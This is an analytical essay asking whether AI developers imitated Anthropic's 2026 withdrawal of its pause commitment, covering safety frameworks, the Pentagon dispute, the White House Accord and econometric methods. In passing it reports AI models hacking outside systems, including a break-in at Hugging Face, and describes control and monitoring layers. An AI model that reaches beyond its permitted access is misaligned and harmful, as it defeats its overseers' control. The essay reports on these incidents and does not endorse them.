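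Google changed its rule on when to retest a model. Under version 3.0, it carried out a further risk assessment whenever an updated model had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, it carries out a full assessment only if the improvement could also materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google can use lighter tests to confirm that the model remains below the dangerous levels, and it can skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers.

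The April rule is a real loosening, and it came after the withdrawal, but Google seems more likely to have been bringing its policy into line with its existing practice than following Anthropic's example. Twelve days before the withdrawal, Google had drawn criticism for relying at first on older tests when it released its "Deep Think" update, and the April rule would have made that easier to defend. Anthropic did the same when it lengthened its testing interval after missing a deadline.

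OpenAI told the Institute that outside testing of its model had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The Institute said this left the risks of internal use largely unassessed. Without the same information about OpenAI's earlier models, nobody can tell whether the company tested later than it had before February.

Under its new document, OpenAI will also decide at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This exception suggests that OpenAI expects to release models frequently, since it would be of little use to a company that released one a year.

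In April, Meta presented a safety and preparedness report for its Muse Spark model along with the new framework. Anthropic's critics had predicted movement in the opposite direction. However, California's law already required developers to publish such reports, so this is weaker evidence of a voluntary improvement.

One report might fit the imitation view, but its dates are too vague to tell. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation which found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July, so the executives may have dismissed the warnings in March or April, soon after Anthropic's withdrawal, or in January, before it could have influenced them. Even the later dates would show only that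 OpenAI was careless at that time, not that it had been more careful before.

### OpenAI's decisions in August

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed part of its work. It had determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the critical cybersecurity threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. It was also dealing with the Hugging Face breach, which involved a different unreleased model.

The two-week pause and the hold on OpenAI's largest planned run both involved reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for doing well. Axios reported that OpenAI also kept a significant number of research projects on Astra and cybersecurity paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. The company promised stronger monitoring throughout development, earlier safeguards for alignment and security, and more computing power to study how its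 models reason and act.

These decisions are hard to reconcile with strong imitation. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development once a model reached "Critical" capability. Six months after Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, OpenAI thought a model might be at that level and held back work on it until security improved. If OpenAI's executives had taken Anthropic's decision as permission to ignore such rules, they probably would have ignored them then.

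OpenAI might have paused even without the written rule, since an embarrassing break-in would have given any company a reason to slow down. OpenAI insisted, however, that the measures were part of a broader tightening and not just a reaction to the breach. Karnofsky had doubted that any frontier company would pause for long because of a policy like Anthropic's, and two weeks is too short to refute him. The episode fits the no-response view well, since a dangerous capability and a security incident are enough to explain what OpenAI did.

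OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The timing uncomfortably resembles that of Anthropic, which replaced its threshold for automated research just as its models were getting close to it. But OpenAI had mostly drawn up its thresholds in 2023, and a company learns whether a threshold is workable only when a model gets near it, so OpenAI had reason to rewrite the framework regardless of what Anthropic did. The content of the new version will matter more than its timing. If OpenAI removes the requirement for safeguards during development, or makes it depend on having a lead over competitors, that will be the strongest textual evidence for the imitation view. Keeping the requirement and adding August's security measures would be evidence against it.

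OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to raise standards and to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He presented competitors as a source of danger, not as a reason to relax standards.

### The September calls for a slower pace

On Saturday 12 September 2026, the heads of several rival developers publicly agreed with Anthropic within a single day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the sequence, in US Eastern time:

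- **10 a.m.** Amodei published an essay arguing that developers needed to pace the development of new models. He warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months.
- **About 11 a.m.** Musk quoted the essay and endorsed it in three words. He had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.
- **12.30 p.m.** Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier".
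- **7 p.m.** Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct and said that the details needed work.

Berkowitz mentions no similar statement from Meta.

Rivals replied quickly, so they do react to Anthropic in public, which someone who holds the no-response view might not expect. But that view is about risks, and none of the three replies included a date, a limit or a delay. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, made the same complaint that night. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, the calls were either a bid for regulation that would favour them or an election stunt.

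The companies also had reasons of their own to speak up. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Altman had already changed his emphasis the day before the essay, when he said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

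The calls best fit the third view, that rivals respond to the terms a company offers. Amodei was asking for a slower pace that others would share, and even he argued that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead applies a similar condition to a company.

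OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, and Anthropic delayed training its next model in November. But on 29 September OpenAI also announced a large set of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. A company can pause one model and still sell others, but this was not the general restraint a reader might have expected from the calls of 12 September, less than three weeks earlier.

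### The White House Accord

The same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from President Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

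1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

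The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four layers is a promise to pause, so the Accord did not restore the one Anthropic had withdrawn in February.

The signatories' pledge goes beyond what some of the rivals had written down, and keeping it would require the biggest changes at the companies that had promised least. In its summer review, the Future of Life Institute found no internal or external audit function in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and no oversight body in xAI's. OpenAI already had outside security audits and a board committee that could reverse its leaders' decisions, and Anthropic had a roughly annual outside review of its procedures.

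Whether they will is uncertain. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the Accord has no penalties or means of enforcement and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". According to Basu, Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies accepting responsibility. Gan's prediction that the Accord won't slow the race is plausible, because a company could set up all four layers and keep training at full speed.

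The Accord gives little support to the imitation view. Companies that had treated Anthropic's withdrawal as permission to promise less were now promising more, at least about audits. It also doesn't show that they were responding to Anthropic's withdrawal, since Trump had brought them together after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. The Accord's clause on unintended access to outside systems addresses those incidents.

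The form of the agreement is closer to what the third view recommends. All six companies accepted the same duties at once, so none of them had to go first. None of the reported duties depends on what the other signatories do, so if one company left, the other five would still owe the public the same audits. However, they would risk only their reputations if they left too.

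## The earlier retreat from bans on military use

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each loosened a limit on military work between January 2024 and February 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. A year after the last of these changes, Anthropic refused to give up two limits it still had, and the Pentagon turned to Anthropic's rivals. This is the most direct test so far of whether rivals displace a company that keeps a limit under pressure.

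### Four changes in thirteen months

Google had the oldest limit on military use. In 2018 its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and the company decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026). In the principles it published that year, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would continue other military work, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

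Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then deleted the military ban without announcing it, though it still told users not to develop or use weapons. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024), the company said it was making the policy clearer. It later said it also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

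Anthropic made a smaller change in June 2024, when it wrote exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. These agencies could use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, including advance warning of military activity. The rules against designing or using weapons still applied.

On 4 November 2024 Meta made an exception to its acceptable use policy and opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, made the company's case in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). He argued that the world would settle on some open standard for AI, and that an American one would be better than a Chinese one.

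Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025. Google's *Responsible AI* cites a "global competition" for AI leadership and a more complex geopolitical landscape. The company now says it will keep its work consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and assess whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

| Date | Company | What it gave up | What it kept | Days since the previous change |
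|---|---|---|---|---:|
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI | Ban on military uses | Ban on developing or using weapons | – |
| 26 June 2024 | Anthropic | Some limits on intelligence work, for selected agencies | Ban on weapons | 168 |
| 4 November 2024 | Meta | Limits on military use of Llama, for American agencies and contractors | Its general use policy for everyone else | 131 |
| 4 February 2025 | Google | Promises on weapons and surveillance | A general commitment to international law | 92 |

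None of the four justified its change by pointing to an American competitor. Meta named China, and Google mentioned competition without naming anyone.

### Why they all moved

Some of this looks like imitation. The intervals between policy changes shrank, and the companies became more open about what they were doing. OpenAI changed a web page without announcing it, and journalists noticed. Ten months later, Meta published a list of fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. A company would behave like this if it expected less criticism because others had gone first. But three intervals are too few to establish a trend, and Meta had good reason to publicize its partners because it wanted agencies to adopt Llama.

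The policy texts show no sign that the companies copied one another. OpenAI deleted a phrase, Anthropic wrote exceptions into contracts, Meta gave permission to a class of customers, and Google replaced a list of prohibited applications with three broad principles.

The developers' shared customer, the Pentagon, explains more of the retreat, since every developer could see the same money. In November 2023, two months before OpenAI's change, the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, called AI a key part of the Pentagon's approach to innovation, although she thought most of the tools on offer were not yet mature enough. The Pentagon later signed agreements worth up to $200 million each, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), and Anthropic had one with that ceiling.

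The change of government does not fully explain the retreat, because three of the four companies retreated from their bans under President Biden. Meta did so the day before the election. Google followed two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported.

Google came closest to citing its rivals. It said it would consider whether a project needed custom research or only "general purpose, widely-available technology", and noted that many organisations were now developing AI for uses such as national security. A company that reasons this way will feel freer to accept military work as competitors' models spread. But Google had listed much the same consideration in 2018, alongside its ban on weapons, so this alone can't explain why Google later dropped the ban.

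Government demand is therefore probably the main reason the companies retreated from their bans, though their rivals' example may have affected the timing. Nothing in the record shows that Google would have kept its weapons pledge if OpenAI had kept its military ban.

Anthropic continued to loosen its restrictions. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in October that the company planned to let agencies conduct cyber operations with a human involved, get recommendations about foreign intelligence, generate material such as war games, and test possible future uses in a closed environment. Axios' source attributed the plan to better and more reliable models across the industry. Anthropic seems to have carried out at least part of the plan, since four months later Amodei listed cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude.

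### Anthropic's refusal

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, according to Defense One (2026). Under that wording, a developer can't forbid any use that the law allows.

Anthropic already supplied the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. On 24 February, the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was due to give Amodei an ultimatum. Two days later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) refused to drop two limits.

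The first limit concerned mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this too. The second limit concerned fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei thought such weapons might eventually be vital to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to run them.

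Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to use emergency powers to force the change, and to designate Anthropic a *supply chain risk*. That label lets the government bar its contractors from using a company's products, and Amodei said no American company had ever received it. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch smoothly to another provider, so he evidently expected a rival to take over.

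The Pentagon and Anthropic were fairly close to agreement when Hegseth ended their talks on Friday 27 February. The Pentagon had offered terms that week with some of Anthropic's own language on surveillance and autonomy, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Anthropic would have let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign surveillance law. But Anthropic wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on commercial bulk data about Americans.

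### Who took the work, and how quickly

| Date in 2026 | Company | Days from the end of Anthropic's talks | Reported standard |
|---|---|---:|---|
| By 23 February | xAI | 4 before | "All lawful use" |
| 27 February | OpenAI | 0 | "All lawful purposes", with further restrictions |
| 27 April | Google | 59 after | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| 1 May | Eight companies | 63 after | "Lawful operational use" |

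The last row comes from the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, which lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Anthropic. SpaceX now includes xAI, as the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) notes.

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal caused a rival to act. On 23 February, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) quoted a source who said the Pentagon had approached OpenAI "to reignite talks with a new sense of urgency", but that the two were "not close" to a deal. The Pentagon was hurrying because it might lose Claude, and it reached a deal with OpenAI four days later.

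Anthropic's refusal probably mattered less for the others. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard while Anthropic was still negotiating. Google was also already in talks, and the Pentagon's 180-day deadline ran out in July, so Google might well have signed by the summer whatever Anthropic did. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) also reports that an official acknowledged the fight was a useful way to set the tone for the other negotiations. Google could therefore have been responding to the warning in that fight as well as to the opening Anthropic left.

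The Pentagon could sign a contract much faster than it could replace a model. Two months after the break, it was still using Claude, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Officials had conceded beforehand that removing Claude would be very disruptive.

The Pentagon also moved far more work away from Anthropic than the company had refused to do. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying intelligence analysis and operational planning, and Amodei said that, to the company's knowledge, its two limits had never hindered the military's use of Claude. Business shifted to rivals, but whether the risk did too depends on whether they allow the two uses that Anthropic refused.

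### Whether the rivals' terms were looser

The answer seems to be yes for xAI, because it accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification, with no reported restrictions.

Google's terms also look looser. According to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, the contract says the Pentagon should not use Google's models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", but gives Google no veto. Axios adds that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

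OpenAI's terms are harder to judge. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. It sets out Anthropic's two red lines and adds a third, a ban on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, controls the software that screens their use, and keeps its own cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract doesn't cover.

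The contract's wording is weaker than the red lines. It bars the Pentagon from using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic had objected that the models were unreliable, whatever the law required. The original text on surveillance prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. Transformer pointed out that the Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Congress in 2021 that it buys smartphone location data and believes it needs no warrant. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships conceded that the company couldn't protect against an agency buying commercial data.

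On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional clause that addresses this gap. The clause, which Transformer's article doesn't discuss, prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. This is close to the promise Anthropic had failed to get. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI's terms are stricter on that point than what Anthropic had offered.

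The ban still covers only "intentional" surveillance and applies "consistent with applicable laws", which leaves room for dispute over whether it covers purchases that the government considers legal. Outsiders also can't check what happens on a classified network, a concern The Intercept (2026) raised about the whole agreement. So OpenAI's original terms were looser than the ones Anthropic wanted. The revised terms may be only slightly looser on surveillance, but they still look looser on weapons unless the restriction to the cloud works as OpenAI says.

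However, OpenAI's care may have little effect on total displacement, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier for any task. If OpenAI refuses to analyse bulk data on Americans, officials can try Grok or Gemini, provided those models are good enough. Displacement could be nearly complete for the two uses that Anthropic refused, even if most of its rivals refused them too. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used any model for either purpose, and OpenAI says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it.

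### Pressure in the other direction

Anthropic's stand also seems to have pushed its rivals to promise more. In its post, OpenAI answers Anthropic's two objections one by one. It also added the clause on commercial data within three days of signing, after critics had asked how its deal differed from the one Anthropic turned down. By contrast, no company mentioned an American rival in the earlier round of changes.

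On the day of Amodei's statement, more than 100 Google workers asked their chief scientist for similar limits, according to Fortune (2026), and close to 600 signed a letter against the Google contract when news of it leaked in April. In 2018 an employee revolt had led Google to drop Project Maven, but this time the company signed the contract despite the opposition.

Google and OpenAI were nevertheless selective about military work, rather than simply taking whatever Anthropic left behind. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Axios reported that OpenAI limited its own bid for drone work to translating voice commands into digital instructions, leaving out drone control and target selection.

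### The court rulings

In March the government formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both designations. Late that month a federal district court found the Pentagon's measures unlawful and blocked them with a preliminary injunction, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. In August a court in California ruled that one designation was invalid, and that it was unconstitutional because the government had used it to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

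Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the government.

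Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

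The majority's reasoning could also affect Anthropic's rivals. The judges relied partly on Anthropic's training restrictions into Claude and its theoretical ability to change the model through updates. OpenAI advertises similar control as its main protection against misuse. If the ruling stands, a developer that insists on technical limits runs a legal risk that a developer with Google's reported terms largely avoids.

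### Why a pause is different

The Pentagon is a single customer that could choose a replacement for Anthropic and sign with it the same day. No customer orders reckless training, so any shift of business after a developer halted training would probably take months or years. The Pentagon also threatened to punish Anthropic for refusing, which gave rivals a reason to sign that was unrelated to Anthropic's absence, whereas no government has threatened a developer for promising to pause training.

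Surveillance is also a form of misuse, and displacement should be strongest for misuse. The Pentagon case is therefore weaker evidence about loss of control, where one company's restraint matters more.

A company's position on military work is a poor guide to its position on catastrophic risk. Google used the same post to announce the end of its weapons pledge and to publish an expanded Frontier Safety Framework, which added security recommendations and a section on models that might deliberately undermine human control.

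## How to tell a rival's response from everything else that changed

Anthropic's break with the Pentagon and OpenAI's deal on the same day are fairly easy to connect as cause and effect. There is no such direct link between Anthropic dropping its pause commitment three days earlier and what its rivals did next. If a competitor cut its testing from 40 days to 30 that spring, it might have been following Anthropic, or it might have made the cut anyway.

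Economists have good tools for this kind of problem, but most of those tools were designed for cases with hundreds of shops or dozens of states, some of which the event didn't affect. Here about five companies matter, and all of them follow each other's news.

### What else changed in 2026

| When | What happened | What it could do to rivals by itself |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the year | California's SB 53 was in force and European deadlines were approaching | Prompt new frameworks, worded for regulators |
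| First half of the year | AI capabilities jumped, above all in hacking | Prompt stronger safeguards, or a rush to catch up |
| 24–27 February | The Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum, then cut it off | Bring rivals new business, and make limits look costly |
| 20 March | The White House asked Congress to override state AI laws | Reduce the fear of regulation |
| 2 April to 8 July | Anthropic revised its new policy four times | Prompt reactions to a different text from February's |
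| From June | The US government restricted some releases | Lengthen the gaps between releases |
| July | An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face | Make developers more careful |
| 29 September | Six companies signed the White House Accord | Add audits and board oversight |

The Pentagon dispute is the hardest of these changes for a researcher to separate from the withdrawal, because the ultimatum came on the same day (Hendrix, *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, 2026). That Friday, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reports that Hegseth also wanted every firm that worked for the Pentagon to stop doing business with the company.

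A rival that won customers in March may therefore have won them because of the government's order. A rival that promised less in April may have done so because it concluded that the government punishes companies for setting limits, without considering Anthropic's safety policy at all.

The jump in capabilities also gave every developer a reason to change its tests. Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, according to the Future of Life Institute, and wrote working attacks, sometimes for $50 a run or less. A company whose next model might do the same would have rethought its safeguards regardless of what Anthropic had promised.

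Some commitments were already weakening before February. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that some revisions had made commitments vaguer or weaker without a clear justification, and that several companies already measured their risk relative to competitors. Further weakening after February could be a continuation of that trend.

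### Comparing before with after

The simplest method is to measure something like testing time before and after 24 February and attribute the difference to the withdrawal. As Mealli and Viviens (2025) explain in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference*, this assumes that the average would have stayed the same if the event had never happened. The table above makes that assumption implausible for AI companies in 2026.

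A researcher can relax the assumption and accept a range instead of a single answer. Suppose that testing time fell by 10 days, and that without the withdrawal it would have moved by at most *k* days in either direction. The effect of the withdrawal then lies between −10 − *k* and −10 + *k*. If *k* is 4, the withdrawal cut testing by between 6 and 14 days. Once *k* reaches 10, the range includes zero, and the fall may have had nothing to do with Anthropic. The disagreement then narrows to whether the law, the Pentagon and a new generation of models could have shifted testing by 10 days, which they probably could have.

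The method also needs a baseline from before competitors knew about the change. Anthropic's staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. If any of that discussion reached competitors, the comparison would treat any response they made before the announcement as their normal behaviour.

### A comparison group that read the same news

*Difference-in-differences* is the usual way to account for other things that changed at the same time. The researcher measures how much a comparison group changed over the same period and subtracts that from the change in the affected group. The method assumes that the event didn't affect the comparison group. It also assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event.

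In an invented example, two firms modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's and four did not. Their average testing times are:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two followers | 40 days | 30 days | −10 |
| Four other firms | 30 days | 26 days | −4 |
| Difference | 10 days | 4 days | −6 |

The standard reading is that testing was getting shorter by four days everywhere, and that the withdrawal took another six days off the followers' tests. But this is right only if the four other firms ignored the withdrawal. Mealli and Viviens prove that when the event may have affected both groups, parallel trends give only the gap between the two effects:

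difference-in-differences = effect on followers − effect on other firms

The same observations therefore fit very different stories, depending on how testing would have changed without the withdrawal.

| Change that would have happened anyway | Effect on each follower | Effect on each other firm | Difference-in-differences | Effect summed over all six firms |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −1 day | −9 | −3 | −6 | −30 |
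| −4 days | −6 | 0 | −6 | −12 |
| −7 days | −3 | +3 | −6 | +6 |
| −10 days | 0 | +6 | −6 | +24 |

In the top row, every firm imitates Anthropic, and the industry loses 30 days of testing. In the bottom row, the followers don't react and the other firms become more careful. The response ratio depends on the rivals' combined reaction, shown in the last column, and the method can't show even whether that reaction is positive or negative. If all six firms had cut their tests by the same amount because of Anthropic, the estimate would be zero, the same as if none of them had responded.

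Extra assumptions narrow this down. If the other firms either ignored the withdrawal or imitated it, the followers must have cut their tests by at least six days because of it, and the standard estimate is too small. An alternative that leaves the direction open is to assume that the followers reacted at least as strongly as the other firms. Mealli and Viviens show that the estimate then has the right sign for the followers, and with these numbers their cut is at least three days. That assumption is reasonable if companies respond to the loss of a template, but much less safe if they respond to competitive pressure, since a firm with an entirely different framework could be Anthropic's closest competitor.

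This problem arises even with better data than AI researchers are likely to have. Mealli and Viviens revisit David Card and Alan Krueger's study of New Jersey's 1992 minimum wage increase, from $4.25 to $5.05. Average employment at the New Jersey fast food restaurants Card and Krueger surveyed rose from 20.44 full-time equivalents to 21.03. In eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage didn't change, it fell from 23.33 to 21.17. The difference-in-differences estimate is a gain of 2.75 full-time equivalents per restaurant, and almost four fifths of it comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. If some Pennsylvanians left for better-paid jobs in New Jersey, the wage increase helped cause that fall, and their departure adds to the estimated gain for New Jersey.

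Dropping firms that were themselves affected from the comparison group doesn't help much. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) calls this the pure-donor method and warns that the affected units are often the ones needed for a good comparison. For example, a drug company didn't react to Anthropic's policy, but its testing times don't help estimate how long OpenAI would otherwise have tested.

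Even cancelling pledges at random wouldn't be enough to isolate a rival's response. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) recounts Michael Sobel's result that comparing group averages mixes direct effects with spillovers, even in a randomised trial. Sobel's solution was to sort people into clusters whose members influence only each other. An experimenter can do that with pairs of volunteers who never meet other pairs, but frontier AI developers all belong to one industry and can't be separated this way.

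### Ranking rivals by exposure

When an event reaches everyone, a researcher can still compare those it affected a lot with those it affected a little. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) describes how Card did this for a federal minimum wage increase. The increase applied in every state, so no state could serve as a control. Card instead checked whether teenage employment changed more in states where a larger share of teenagers had been earning less than the new minimum.

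Anthropic's rivals could be ranked in at least three ways by how much its withdrawal would affect them. The first would put OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top, because Anthropic says they adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within months, which makes them the most affected if its framework no longer serves as a template. A ranking by promises would add Meta, G42 and Microsoft, which also had conditions for halting both development and deployment. A ranking by capability would fit the theory that a faster Anthropic puts pressure on its nearest competitors, and it might place xAI above companies with far better policies.

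With so few firms, using a different ranking could reverse the result, so a researcher should choose and publish the ranking before looking at what the companies did.

The bigger difficulty is an assumption that Callaway and colleagues call *strong parallel trends*. Ordinary parallel trends concern only what would have happened without the event. Interpreting differences between high and low exposure also requires assuming that the highly exposed firms would have reacted to low exposure just as the less exposed firms did. Here, that means assuming that if OpenAI had owed as little to Anthropic's policy as xAI did, it would have responded as xAI did. This is hard to believe because the two companies have such different attitudes to safety. Checking that both had moved in parallel before February wouldn't test the assumption, because neither had yet reacted to the event.

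Ranking companies by exposure also leaves the total effect unknown. *Early life exposure to measles and later-life outcomes (2023)*, a study of a vaccine's introduction, had no untreated group, so it could not identify the level of the effect from the ordinary parallel trends assumption. Similarly, a perfect ranking of AI companies might show that the most exposed cut testing by six days more than the least exposed, but not whether the least exposed cut theirs by zero days or by ten.

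### Placebo dates and the smallest possible p-value

A researcher who finds a sharp fall in testing after 24 February can check whether it is unusual by repeating the analysis as if the withdrawal had happened on an earlier date, such as 24 September 2025. If fake dates produce falls just as large, the fall after the real date is little evidence of a response to the withdrawal. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online (2025)* distinguishes such placebo dates from a permutation test, which keeps the date and shuffles who received the treatment.

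Placebo dates work poorly for written policies. Most rivals revise their frameworks no more than twice a year, so nothing happens around most placebo dates. The time spent testing each model would be a better measure, because every release adds an observation, but companies don't publish it in a consistent form. A placebo test could at most show that something unusual happened in late February 2026. It couldn't separate the effect of a safety policy from that of an ultimatum issued on the same day.

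A permutation test tackles a different worry, that a gap between exposed and unexposed firms arose by luck. The researcher works out the gap for every possible way of labelling the firms. The p-value is the share of labellings that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. *Cluster-Robust Inference (2022)* counts the labellings in the standard way. With G firms, of which G₁ are exposed, there are

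G! ÷ (G₁! × (G − G₁)!)

The smallest possible p-value is one divided by that number, and researchers conventionally want a p-value below 5%.

| Firms compared | Exposed | Possible labellings | Smallest p-value, testing one direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI | 2 | 6 | 17% |
| The six firms in the invented example | 2 | 15 | 6.7% |
| The Future of Life Institute's companies, without Anthropic | 2 | 28 | 3.6% |
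| METR's list, without Anthropic | 5 | 462 | 0.2% |

With the four main American rivals, then, no pattern of behaviour could be statistically significant. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had stopped testing while Meta and xAI doubled their tests, the p-value would still be 17%. A finding of "no significant response" among these four was guaranteed, so it can't support the view that rivals take the same risks whether or not a competitor withdraws.

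Adding companies can lower the p-value, but METR's list includes Naver, Cohere and Magic, whose reactions to Anthropic are not the main concern. The calculation also treats every labelling as equally likely, even though companies chose whether to write frameworks like Anthropic's, for reasons that probably still affect how they test. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences? (2022)* adds that the test's exact guarantee applies to the hypothesis that no company reacted at all, which may be less interesting than whether they reacted on average.

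A test that singles out one firm does slightly worse. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, show that with N units to compare, its p-values come in steps of 1/N, so it cannot find a significant effect at any threshold below 1/N. With data from 39 American states, the test showed that smoking in California fell unusually after the state's 1988 tobacco tax, with a p-value of 1/39, or 2.6%. If Anthropic is one of five comparable developers, the smallest possible p-value is 20%, and reaching 5% would take twenty developers.

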